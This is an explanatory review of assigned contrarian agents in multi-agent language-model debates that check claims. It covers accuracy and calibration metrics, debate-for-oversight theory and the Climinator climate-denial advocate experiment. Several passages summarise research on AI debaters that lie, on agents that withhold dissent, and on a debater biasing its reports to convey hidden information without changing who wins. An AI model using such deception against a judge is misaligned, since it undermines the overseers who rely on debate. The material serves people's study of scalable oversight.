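# Contrarian roles in language-model debates that check claims: effects on accuracy and calibration

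## What an assigned contrarian is, and how its effect is measured

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Researchers now build much of this software from large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In one family of designs, called multi-agent debate, several copies of a model argue over the claim before the system gives a verdict. Each copy has its own instructions and is called an agent. The technique has spread quickly. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of it, with 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although its search covered 2025 only to July.

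*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes two uses of debate. In debate for oversight, models argue against each other so that a judge can evaluate answers that would be too hard for it to verify without help. In debate for answer generation, models exchange and revise answers to improve their joint output. Fact-checking systems use elements of both.

Some designers also assign one agent to disagree, hoping that opposition will expose weak reasoning. On a settled scientific question, though, that agent has to argue against the evidence. It may mislead the judge, or it may leave the verdict unchanged but make the question look open. Critics of journalism have long complained of the same distortion, which they call false balance, where two sides are presented as comparably supported even though the evidence or expert opinion strongly favors one.

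### The parts of a debate

A fact-checking system that uses debate starts with a claim and a body of evidence, which all the agents may share or the designer may divide among them. *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses a language model to extract from a set of articles the passages that support the claim and the passages that refute it. Two opposing agents then open with one set each. For the claim "Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming", which climate scientists overwhelmingly accept, one agent would get evidence from studies that trace the warming to greenhouse gases, and the other would get whatever the search had found on solar cycles and natural variability.

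Motger and colleagues distinguish an agent's role, which is its function in the exchange (debater, judge, summarizer and so on), from its stance, a position that the designer fixes in advance and the agent must defend. In just over half of the 151 designs they counted, the debaters received no persona beyond the task itself, so they argued for whatever answer they reached. In 81.5% of the designs, every agent in a debate used the same underlying model, so a contrarian in such a debate differs from the others only in its prompt.

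The agents argue in rounds. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a typical follow-up prompt between rounds. Each agent reviews its previous answer beside the other agents' answers, reasoning and confidence scores, states whether it keeps or changes its answer, and gives a new confidence score from 0 to 100. On the warming claim, two agents might cite the greenhouse-gas studies and answer "supported", while a contrarian replies that the climate has always changed. In the next round, the two agents can rebut that point, ignore it, or lower their scores.

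The last role is the judge, the model or person that reads the arguments and gives the verdict. Some studies call it a mediator or moderator. Motger and colleagues found a single-agent judge in 38.4% of designs; in many of the others, the debaters vote. The judge in the health checker can also call another round if it finds neither side convincing. The correct verdict for the warming claim is "supported". The judge may also give a numerical confidence rating. An abstention is a verdict of "not enough information" or any other refusal to decide.

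### Three kinds of opponent

An assigned contrarian is an agent instructed to argue against the scientific consensus, whatever it would conclude on its own. Because it opposes the consensus and not the other agents, its position does not depend on their answers. *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2024) tests an example, a climate-denial advocate added to a climate fact-checker. However, that advocate judged each claim from its stance and could still return any verdict, including "not enough information".

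A devil's advocate argues against the group's current answer, whether or not that answer is the consensus. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) benchmarked a design with an "angel" that answers the question and a "devil" whose prompt begins "You disagree with my answer." The devil in *RedDebate* (2025), a system that uses debate to make model responses safer, must always disagree with the agents named in its prompt, "regardless of their correctness".

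In a fixed-side debate, one agent must argue that the claim is true and another that it is false. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim checker of this kind. A supporter and an attacker write arguments for and against every claim, a judge model picks the more persuasive argument from each opposing pair, and a formula turns the results into a probability that the claim is true. The system labels the claim true if that probability exceeds 0.5.

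An assigned contrarian opposes the consensus, which means defending the claim being checked when that claim denies the consensus. For example, if the claim is "Recent warming is natural, and humans did not cause it", the contrarian defends it, while the attacker in a fixed-side debate argues for the mainstream view. Such claims are common enough that *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) includes a category for denial of human responsibility for climate change in its scheme for labeling online comments.

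| | "Human activity is the main cause of recent warming" | "Recent warming is natural, and humans did not cause it" |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus verdict | supported | refuted |
| Assigned contrarian | argues that the claim is false | argues that the claim is true |
| Devil's advocate, group has it right | argues that the claim is false | argues that the claim is true |
| Devil's advocate, group has it wrong | argues that the claim is true | argues that the claim is false |
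| Fixed-side debate | one agent on each side | one agent on each side |

The table also shows that the assigned contrarian and the devil's advocate take the same side whenever the group has already reached the consensus verdict. If the agents are right on 97 of 100 settled true-or-false claims, a devil's advocate argues for the wrong verdict 97 times and for the right one 3 times. A contrarian argues for the wrong verdict all 100 times, including on the three claims the group got wrong. In a fixed-side debate, how often the attacker is right depends on the mix of claims. Each of the three test sets that Wadhwa and colleagues used holds 250 true and 250 false claims, so their attacker is on the right side exactly half the time, and a judge has far more to gain from listening to it than to a contrarian or devil's advocate.

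Whether an agent is a contrarian depends on its instructions, and its name is a poor guide to which kind of opponent a study used. Some critics are not assigned a side. The "skeptic" in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* challenges weak reasoning and searches for inconsistencies, but its prompt does not require it to reach the opposite answer. The "auditor" in *The Confident Liar* (2026) writes a critical response to another agent's answer.

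### Counting verdicts

Researchers usually evaluate debate by its final accuracy, as *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) points out. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, and abstentions complicate it at once. If a system checks $N$ claims, abstains on $A$ of them and gets $C$ right, there are two accuracies to report:

$$\text{accuracy over all claims} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{accuracy over decided claims} = \frac{C}{N-A}$$

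Accuracy on decided claims and accuracy on all claims can be very far apart. One agent in the climate fact-checker, which drew on a small collection of World Meteorological Organization documents, abstained on 80 of 163 claims. It was right on 98.8% of the claims it decided, but on only 50.3% of all claims. An opponent that pushes a judge into abstaining can therefore leave accuracy on decided claims unchanged, or even raise it, while the system decides fewer claims.

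Final accuracy also conceals movement in both directions. A harmful flip is a change from a correct verdict to a wrong one after the debate, and a repair is a change from a wrong verdict to a correct one. With $H$ harmful flips and $R$ repairs over $N$ claims, and abstentions counted as errors,

$$\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before} = \frac{R - H}{N}$$

A debate that corrects ten wrong answers and makes ten correct ones wrong has the same final accuracy as a debate that changes nothing. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the two kinds of change separately. In consultancy, a comparison condition in which a single adviser argues for one assigned side, right or wrong, correct-to-wrong changes slightly outnumbered wrong-to-correct ones (22.50 against 20.00). In debates within a subtopic, the figures were 4.35 and 20.65. The rate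 of correction was nearly the same in both conditions, so they differed almost entirely in how often correct answers became wrong.

Flip counts need their own control because a model may change its answer just because it is asked again. Qian raises this problem and warns against treating disagreement as evidence of influence. In his experiments on 50 opinion questions, between 9.5% and 19.3% of replies reported strong agreement under hostile instructions, compared with 70.7% to 96.3% under friendly ones. Yet in every configuration, the agents ended with the option they had started with in over 90% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so the changes he did see can't be classed as repairs or harmful flips. His result does mean that a contrarian can make a transcript look much more contentious without changing any agent's verdict.

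### Counting confidence

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that are right. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Language models in debates can be badly calibrated. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, in line with their stated confidence, but answers with confidence of 0.9 or more were right only about 58% of the time.

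Two measures put a number on this. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome. If $c_i$ is the confidence in verdict $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 when the verdict is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A judge that always says 50% scores 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of verdicts with similar confidence. To compute it, a researcher sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each bin $b$, and weights each gap by the number of verdicts $n_b$ in the bin:

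$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Now suppose a judge checks 100 settled climate claims, gets 97 right and states 97% confidence every time. Its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is

$$\frac{97 \times (0.97-1)^2 + 3 \times (0.97-0)^2}{100} \approx 0.029$$

An assigned contrarian joins the debate. The judge hears it out on every claim and gives the same 100 verdicts, but now at 70% confidence. Its Brier score becomes

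$$\frac{97 \times (0.70-1)^2 + 3 \times (0.70-0)^2}{100} \approx 0.102$$

and its ECE goes from zero to 27 points, the distance between 70% and 97%. Accuracy has not moved, and there are no harmful flips and no repairs. The judge has nonetheless become much less sure of settled facts. When confidence is the same on every claim, the Brier score equals $a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$, where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is confidence, so the whole of the increase here, about 0.073, is the square of the 27-point gap.

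The loss has practical consequences even though no verdict changes. A reader who sees "70% likely" beside the claim that humans are warming the planet will reasonably conclude that the claim is in some doubt. A system that abstains below 75% confidence would answer all 100 claims without the contrarian and none with it.

Lower confidence can sometimes help, however. If the judge had dropped to 70% only on its three wrong verdicts and stayed at 97% on the others, its Brier score would have improved to about 0.016. Its ECE would have worsened from zero to about 5 points, because the 97 verdicts at 97% would all be right and the three at 70% would all be wrong. ECE measures how closely stated confidence matches average accuracy, not how well the judge separates right verdicts from wrong ones. A study that reports only ECE can therefore underrate a useful contrarian, and one that reports both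 measures is much easier to interpret.

### Three questions for every study

Few experiments use an agent that opposes the consensus, so most of the evidence comes from similar designs. Their relevance depends heavily on whether the opponent was assigned a side known to be wrong. In one of the closest designs, a setup by Chen and colleagues that Motger and colleagues describe, one debater argues for the correct answer and the other for the strongest incorrect option. The experimenters know which side is wrong, but the judge does not. A devil's advocate attacking a group that is usually right is also fairly close. A debate with fixed sides over an even mix of true and false claims is less relevant, because any gain may come from the half of the claims on which the opponent was right.

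Qian observes that the choice of baseline determines what an improvement can establish. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found debate more accurate than consultancy for every type of judge it tested, human and machine. That is good evidence that judges do better with two advocates than with one who may be arguing for a falsehood, but it doesn't show whether they would have done as well with no advocate. Smit and colleagues compared the final verdict with the first agent's opening answer and found that debate in the angel-and-devil design made answers worse on average. Debate also uses more computation than a single answer, so a fair test includes a simpler method given the same amount of computation, such as a vote over repeated answers. The cleanest way to isolate a contrarian's effect is to replace the contrarian with a neutral agent in the same system, keeping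 the number of agents, the rounds and the amount of text the same.

A study that records only verdicts can miss a contrarian's effect on the judge's confidence, and it would have found no effect in the 97-of-100 example. The rule that Wadhwa and colleagues use can also miss this effect, since a claim whose probability falls from 0.97 to 0.70 is still above 0.5 and keeps its label. To measure confidence, researchers can ask the judge to state a number or read the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer, and the two results may differ. Either way, they need to measure confidence both before and after the contrarian's arguments, because an overconfident judge may be better calibrated once it has lost some certainty.

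## Theory: when opposition can help a verdict and when it cannot

The argument for adding an opponent comes from work on using debate to oversee AI systems. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) designed a game that uses competing arguments to train honest systems, and most theoretical work on debate starts from it.

### The debate game

Two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until one of them sees nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge, a human, then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two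 weeks. The judge might not have thought of these points alone, but can weigh each one as it comes up.

Irving and colleagues describe all possible arguments and replies as a tree too large for anyone to read. Each agent steers toward the weakest point in the other's case, so a single path through the tree can be good evidence about the whole. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to fast computation can check proposed answers to problems in the class NP. If two perfect debaters argue before the same judge, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

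That result assumes optimal play. With real debaters and judges, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. They tested it with images of handwritten digits, using an image classifier that saw only a few pixels as the judge. An honest player argued for the true digit, a liar argued for a false digit it had committed to in advance, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to commit in advance, the honest player's win rate at six pixels fell to 74.4%.

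The experiment shows that honesty can beat lying, but not that the liar improved the verdict, because the comparison was with random pixels. An honest player who chose all six pixels might have done better. The players also could not fake a pixel, whereas a language model can misdescribe a study.

Fact-checking with an assigned contrarian differs from this game. In the game, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues list it as an advantage that "no one is forced to lie", and they assign a liar only in experiments, to test whether honesty wins. They also propose debate mainly as a training method, after which an agent can answer without debating. The designer of a fact-checker, by contrast, typically orders an ordinary language model to defend a position and runs a debate on each claim. The theory gives no reason to expect the contrarian to be honest,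 since its instructions rule that out on most settled claims.

*Against Homogeneous Consensus*, a 2026 position paper, is more favorable to a permanent opponent. It argues that AI agents tuned for consensus and coherence become echo chambers that reinforce whichever scientific theory already dominates. It proposes pairing a "Proposer" aligned with the consensus with a "Challenger" that keeps trying to falsify the Proposer's account. In a simulated discussion of the causes of Alzheimer's disease, this arrangement raised the hypothesis that infection plays a part, which consensus-driven agents ignored. The simulation is an illustration and did not test whether verdicts became more accurate. The cause of Alzheimer's is also an open question, and hearing a wrong idea does little harm to a researcher looking for neglected ones, but it can do much more harm to a reader who wants a verdict on a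 settled claim.

### How a true answer can lose

Irving and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. Judges may believe whatever fits their existing views, be unable to follow the argument, or be poor at combining many separate lines of evidence, since a debate tends to narrow to one. The agents also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger agent could tell lies that its opponent can't refute.

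Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, showed mathematically that debate can fail even when nobody lies. In their model, each argument reveals one true fact, and the judge updates correctly on every fact but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it. Some questions are then unfair to one side. If a claim is true only when ten conditions all hold, its defender has to establish all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. An opponent can also stall by raising a true but misleading point that takes one or more turns to explain away. In other debates, the judge's belief swings with each new fact, so the outcome depends on when the debate stops.

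The part of their analysis closest to false balance concerns independent pieces of evidence. Each piece multiplies the judge's odds by some factor, and each debater plays the strongest pieces on its own side. Suppose ten pieces favor a claim, two count against it, and each shifts the odds by a factor of three. A judge who starts at even odds and sees all twelve reaches odds of $3^{8}$, or 6,561 to 1, in favor. If each side gets only two turns, the arguments cancel and the judge ends at 50%. With three turns each, the opponent runs out of evidence and must say something irrelevant, so the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. With five turns each, they are 27 to 1, or about 96%.

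If the supporter had presented its two pieces with no opponent, the judge would have ended at 90%, much nearer the truth. Every statement in this example is accurate, and the distortion comes from giving equal time to unequal bodies of evidence. Longer debates reduce it. A judge who realized that the opponent had presented all its evidence could also correct for the distortion, but the judge in this model does not.

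Even when the verdict is correct, a debater may be able to influence what else the debate conveys. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that many different arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them to serve another aim. In the formal protocol the paper analyzes, a debater can slightly bias its reports without changing who wins, and the information it conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The result concerns a hidden variable in an idealized debate, and the paper includes no test on readers, but it gives a formal reason to examine what a contrarian's transcript conveys as well as the verdict.

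### The break-even condition

None of these objections says how good the arguments have to be before opposition pays off. That depends on how often the judge was right to begin with. Let $p$ be the share of claims on which the judge is right before hearing the opponent. Let $r$ be the number of repairs as a share of the wrong verdicts, and $h$ the number of harmful flips as a share of the correct ones. Afterward the judge is right on the correct verdicts that survived plus the wrong ones it repaired:

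$$\text{accuracy after} = p(1-h) + (1-p)\,r$$

Subtracting $p$ gives the change in accuracy, $(1-p)\,r - p\,h$. Opposition therefore helps only when

$$(1-p)\,r > p\,h, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{r}{h} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the odds that the judge was already correct, and it climbs steeply as accuracy rises.

| Accuracy before the debate | How many times likelier repairs must be than flips | Highest flip rate affordable if every error gets repaired |
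|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 43% |
| 90% | 9 | 11% |
| 97% | 32 | 3.1% |

The same opponent can help a weaker judge and harm a stronger one, even if it is very good by most standards. Suppose it corrects 40% of wrong verdicts and flips 5% of correct ones. A judge that starts at 70% accuracy gains 12 points from the corrections and loses 3.5 to the flips, ending at 78.5%. A judge that starts at 97% gains 1.2 points and loses 4.85, ending at about 93.4%.

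This also explains why results from debate research transfer poorly to settled science. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people judge questions about short stories they had not read. In 91% of the debates, the judge began with 45% to 55% confidence in each answer, so debate would improve accuracy if repairs outnumbered flips. Judges reached 84% accuracy with two human debaters and 74% in consultancy. When GPT-4 argued, the researchers found no difference between the two formats. Their result is good evidence that debate can inform a judge who starts out knowing nothing, but a fact-checker that is already right on 97% of claims has few errors to repair and many correct verdicts that debate could flip.

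Research on disagreement can make the starting point look similarly favorable. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines "recovery" as moving from the wrong answer to the correct one and "persistence" as keeping a correct answer. It studies only cases where two advisers disagree and one of them is right, so half of their initial answers are correct and the required ratio is 1. A fact-checker that used an opponent only on doubtful claims would get some of the same benefit, because its accuracy on those claims would be lower.

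The condition is harder for an assigned contrarian to meet than the table suggests. When the judge gets a settled true-or-false claim wrong, the contrarian argues for the same wrong answer, so it can lead to a repair only indirectly, for instance by provoking another agent into a better reply or by arguing so weakly that the judge reconsiders. Without such indirect repairs, $r$ is zero, and any flips reduce accuracy whatever the value of $p$. The exception is when the consensus itself is wrong, which is rare on settled questions.

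A devil's advocate faces the same steep ratio when the group is usually right, but it argues against the group's errors, so it can repair a substantial share of them. The critic that repaired 40% of errors in the example above could be a devil's advocate. A contrarian with the same 5% flip rate and no repairs would take the judge from 70% to 66.5%, and from 97% to about 92.2%. Whether either agent would produce rates like these depends on how well judges resist false arguments, which needs to be tested experimentally.

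### Debates among copies of one model

The argument for a devil's advocate is strongest when a group is confidently wrong, and groups of similar models are prone to exactly that. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, analyzed debates in which every agent reads all the answers from the previous round and then answers again. They treat a model as inferring an underlying idea, or concept, from what it reads and then answering on the basis of that idea. If $x$ is the question, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the previous answers and $\theta$ is a concept, the weight that the model puts on $\theta$ follows

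$$\text{weight on } \theta \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\,\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta)$$

The first two factors are what the model would use on its own. The product is the influence of the other answers, and it grows quickly because each answer multiplies the weight. Suppose five agents each give an answer that is twice as likely under a mistaken concept as under the true one. Together, their answers multiply the odds in favor of the mistake by 32. Adding one dissenting answer that is twice as likely under the true concept reduces this factor only to 16.

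Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes the group's favored concept falls toward zero. They also prove that a large enough bloc of similar answers outweighs both the minority answers and the question itself. The expected accuracy of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception. Adding agents is unlikely to fix this, because models with overlapping training data tend to pick up the same mistakes.

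The first two results hold in the limit of very large groups, and real debates often have only a handful of agents. All of the results also assume that the question and the other answers affect a reply only through the concept that the model infers. The direction of the effect still matters for fact-checking, because the group's inertia protects the verdict from a lone contrarian on settled claims, where the shared view is usually correct. When the whole group is wrong, the same inertia preserves the mistake, and a devil's advocate is one way to overcome it.

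An advocate built from the same model may struggle to add new information. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026), which is about verifying research claims, notes that a role prompt can force agents to behave differently but cannot change a model's weights. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) explains that similar agents soon stop adding information because their outputs are correlated, while a mix of models, prompts or tools continues to add some. A contrarian prompt therefore adds some variety, but it does so by fixing the agent's conclusion in advance.

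Estornell and Liu propose three remedies, none of which requires an agent to defend a set position. The first, diversity pruning, passes only the answers that differ most from each other to the next round. They prove that when at least half the agents share a misconception, this lowers the chance that the debate settles on it. The second keeps the answers most relevant to the question, and the third looks for misconceptions in the answers and tries to refute them. The three improved results on four question-answering benchmarks. Diversity pruning is the most useful one to compare with a contrarian, because it amplifies disagreement the agents already have instead of creating it.

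### When agents withhold dissent

Agents in a group may also disagree without saying so. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a model of this in which every agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, each either correct or incorrect. In every round an agent sees several other agents' statements and works out the majority view. Four behaviors then drive the group:

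- **Withholding.** An agent whose belief conflicts with the majority states the majority view anyway with probability $c$.
- **Internalizing.** An agent that has withheld its belief comes to believe what it said with probability $a$.
- **Reconsidering.** An agent that states its own belief reconsiders with a probability that rises in proportion to the dissent it sees, up to a maximum of $\rho$.
- **Correcting.** An agent that reconsiders ends up with the correct answer with probability $r$, which here applies to agents whether they started right or wrong.

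Mansuri and colleagues then ask whether a small correct minority can grow when nearly everyone else is wrong. A correct agent in that position always faces an incorrect majority. With probability $c$ it withholds, and it keeps its correct belief with probability $1-a$. With probability $1-c$ it speaks up, and it then abandons the correct answer with probability $\rho(1-r)$. By speaking up it also wins over others, adding $\rho r$ new correct agents on average. Adding these together, the correct minority changes by the factor

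$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \rho(2r-1)$$

The quantity $\gamma$ is the net correction rate, the rate of moves from wrong to right minus the rate from right to wrong. The minority grows if $\Lambda$ is above 1, which happens when $c$ is below a critical rate:

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

For example, if $a = 0.5$, $\rho = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, then $\gamma = 0.6$ and $c^* = 0.6/1.1$, or about 0.55. If agents withhold dissent 30% of the time, $\Lambda$ is 1.27 and the correct minority grows. If they withhold it 70% of the time, $\Lambda$ is 0.83 and the minority dies out. When agents are no better than chance at reconsidering, $\gamma$ is zero or negative, and the group cannot recover even if no one withholds dissent. The threshold also applies only if each agent sees at least three others, which rules out a debate between two agents.

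The researchers tested the model on nine language models. They estimated each agent's private belief by asking it the same question in a separate query hidden from the other agents, and they do not claim that the reply is what the agent "really" believes. In their own hiring task, a shared briefing favored the weaker of two candidates, and the evidence for the stronger one was split among five agents. Some teams were instructed to answer honestly and told that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". Others received no instruction or were told to value cohesion. The gain from discussion, meaning the majority's accuracy at the end minus its accuracy at the start, shrank as withholding rose above a team's critical rate.

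Gains also fell with the margin over the critical rate on two outside benchmarks, HiddenBench and the team's adaptation of MedEInst. They were large on HiddenBench, where each of four agents has a clue that rules out one wrong option and only the pooled clues identify the right one. They were small on the adapted MedEInst, a set of medical diagnosis problems in which a shared case description points to the wrong diagnosis and at most three of five agents have the decisive finding. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, the relation was unclear.

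One experiment came closer to showing cause by setting $c$ directly. When the researchers forced $c$ to 1 by replacing agents' public answers with the majority view, the gain nearly vanished. Forcing $c$ to 0 by publishing private answers helped only GPT-4o mini, because it was the only one of the four models tested whose public and private answers had diverged. Switching off step-by-step reasoning increased the gain, because models that reasoned step by step adopted the majority's answer more readily and shared mostly evidence for their own choice.

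The researchers report that the model underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong majority, because it leaves out the effect of private evidence being revealed. When they shuffled the dissent in the transcripts, reconsideration rose in proportion to dissent in only a minority of settings. They therefore interpret $\gamma$ as a record of how beliefs moved, not as the effect of dissent.

These results support letting agents voice real disagreement, which is different from assigning it. No agent in the experiments was told to defend a false answer. The hiring task also gave only 0% to 60% of agents enough evidence to be right at the start, so there were many errors to correct. On settled claims, most agents start out right, and an assigned contrarian has to defend a false answer. In the model, a group that unanimously holds the correct answer keeps it because no agent sees dissent, and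 an assigned contrarian would remove that protection. With the example values above, a correct agent that sees three correct statements and one contrarian statement has a $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.2 = 5\%$ chance of abandoning the right answer in each round. Most agents that abandoned it would probably return, since the majority would still be correct, but the contrarian could lead agents to abandon it again in every round.

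## A climate-denial advocate inside a fact-checking system

Leippold and colleagues came closest to testing an assigned contrarian on settled science when they added a climate-denial advocate to their fact-checker, Climinator. In *Building CLIMINATOR to Combat Misinformation in a Changing Climate*, a post for general readers, the developers say they did this to harden the system against adversarial arguments and refine its reasoning.

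The numbers below come from the team's January 2024 preprint, which describes the experiment in full. The abstract of a revised working paper, *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Claims with Large Language Models* (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2024), leaves out the denial advocate. *npj Climate Action* published the final version under the same title (Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2025).

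### How Climinator reaches a verdict

A language model first splits a claim into smaller claims. Several advocates, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4, then judge it. Most of them use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a fixed collection of documents for relevant passages and the model bases its answer on what the search returns. Four advocates have their own collections:

- **IPCC:** the latest assessment reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research.
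- **WMO:** five reports from the World Meteorological Organization.
- **AbsCC:** about 290,000 abstracts of papers on climate change from 2015 to 2022.
- **S1000:** about 190,000 abstracts by scientists on a Reuters list of 1,000 influential climate researchers.

Each advocate gives a verdict with reasons, rates the evidence and agreement behind that verdict as high, medium or low, and can answer "not enough information". The judge, which Leippold and colleagues call the mediator, is another language model. Its prompt presents it as an authoritative climate scientist, describes all the documents as trustworthy, and ranks the general collection of abstracts below the other three. The prompt also instructs the mediator not to decide by majority vote and to disregard advocates that lack information.

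If the advocates reach contrasting conclusions from different evidence, the mediator sends them follow-up questions. The advocates answer, review the exchange and reconsider their verdicts, and the mediator then decides or asks again. When no advocate changes its assessment, the mediator must close the debate and give a final verdict.

In one example, the system checked a newspaper's claim that the Amazon is near a tipping point from rainforest to savannah. Three advocates rated it mostly accurate. The WMO advocate found only evidence of drying in its reports and answered "not enough information". The mediator treated that answer as a gap in the documents rather than a refutation, ruled the claim mostly accurate, and added that the timing was uncertain.

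Without a contrarian, no debate took place. In the first round, the mediator settled all 170 claims from Climate Feedback, a website where climate scientists rate claims in the media. It also asked no questions about 163 claims from Skeptical Science, a site that rebuts climate myths. Leippold and colleagues attribute the lack of debate to the strong agreement among climate experts, and they introduced the denial advocate partly to see how the system handled a dispute.

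### How contrary the contrarian was

The new advocate drew on two reports, one on physical science and one on fossil fuels, from the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC), a group that Fred Singer founded in 2004 as an alternative to the IPCC. The Heartland Institute, known for promoting climate denial, distributes the NIPCC's reports, which are not peer-reviewed.

The prompt includes the line "you are a climate change denier", defines denial as pseudoscientific, and instructs the advocate to take that position. The other instructions match those of the mainstream advocates, so the contrarian must also follow the majority of the information it receives, avoid inventing anything, and admit when it cannot judge. These instructions conflict with the assigned stance, and the conflict is visible in the advocate's verdicts.

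Leippold and colleagues merged Climate Feedback's twelve ratings into two, counting ratings such as "misleading", "imprecise" and "lacks context" as incorrect. That left 156 incorrect claims and 14 correct ones. The preprint gives verdict counts, precision (the share of claims given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of claims deserving a label that receive it). These figures imply the following breakdown for the contrarian working alone.

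| Contrarian's verdict | 156 claims scientists rated incorrect | 14 claims scientists rated correct |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed the scientists | 79 | 6 |
| Agreed with the scientists | 51 | 2 |
| Not enough information | 26 | 6 |

The climate-denial advocate opposed the scientists on half of the claims (85 of 170). A contrarian assigned to always disagree would have opposed them on every claim, so the experiment tests a milder opponent than the name "climate denier" suggests.

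The advocate's verdicts were even milder on claims from its own side. Leippold and colleagues extracted 81 claims from the executive summary of the NIPCC's physical science report, one of the two documents in the advocate's collection. The advocate could not judge 58 claims, found some fault with 19, and called four mostly accurate and none fully correct. Climinator's final verdicts were more favorable, with 11 claims rated mostly accurate and two correct. These claims had no expert ratings, so the test does not measure accuracy.

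Leippold and colleagues interpret the advocate's difficulty in judging some claims as a sign that climate skepticism lacks soundness. A simpler explanation, at least as likely, is that the advocate missed the relevant passage or followed its instruction to admit insufficient information, since a report that asserts a claim contains some support for it, however poor. GPT-4's own tendency not to endorse such claims may also have contributed.

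Some of the claims are harder to check because they mix truth with error. One claim was that droughts have not become more frequent or intense and that extra carbon dioxide helps plants use water efficiently. Climinator generated follow-up questions, then rejected the part about drought and rated the part about plants mostly accurate, noting that the benefit to plants does not fully offset worsening drought.

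### Accuracy with the contrarian

For the runs with the contrarian, Leippold and colleagues rewrote the mediator's prompt to keep GPT-4's leaning toward the consensus from deciding the outcome. The new prompt no longer casts the mediator as a climate scientist, assures it that the documents are trustworthy, or ranks the sources. It tells the mediator to base its answer mainly on the information supplied and avoid relying on previous knowledge. It also strengthens the rule on follow-up questions, which the mediator "must" now ask unless there is full agreement.

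They tested two versions on the Climate Feedback claims, one with the contrarian against all four mainstream advocates and one with it against only the IPCC advocate. The table compares both versions with systems that had no contrarian and with a rule that labels every claim incorrect. Accuracy is measured over all 170 claims, including undecided ones.

| System | Right | Wrong | No verdict | Accuracy |
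|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climinator, no contrarian | 165 | 5 | 0 | 97.06% |
| Four-to-one, after round 1 | 142 | 1 | 27 | 83.53% |
| Four-to-one, after round 2 | 162 | 8 | 0 | 95.29% |
| One-to-one, after round 1 | 99 | 5 | 66 | 58.24% |
| One-to-one, after round 2 | 162 | 8 | 0 | 95.29% |
| Contrarian alone | 53 | 85 | 32 | 31.18% |
| IPCC advocate alone | 156 | 7 | 7 | 91.76% |
| GPT-4 alone, no documents | 160 | 7 | 3 | 94.12% |
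| Always "incorrect" | 156 | 14 | 0 | 91.76% |

Leippold and colleagues conclude that the debate reliably converges on the scientific consensus. The final verdicts support this, since even with equal numbers of contrarian and mainstream advocates, the system lost only three right answers out of 165. The contrarian did not improve accuracy either.

Labeling every claim incorrect without reading any would score 91.76% (last row of the table), just six claims behind either debate. The IPCC advocate's results imply that six of the seven claims it left undecided were incorrect. Labeling all seven incorrect would have raised its score to 162 correct, the same as both debates, with no opponent, mediator or second round.

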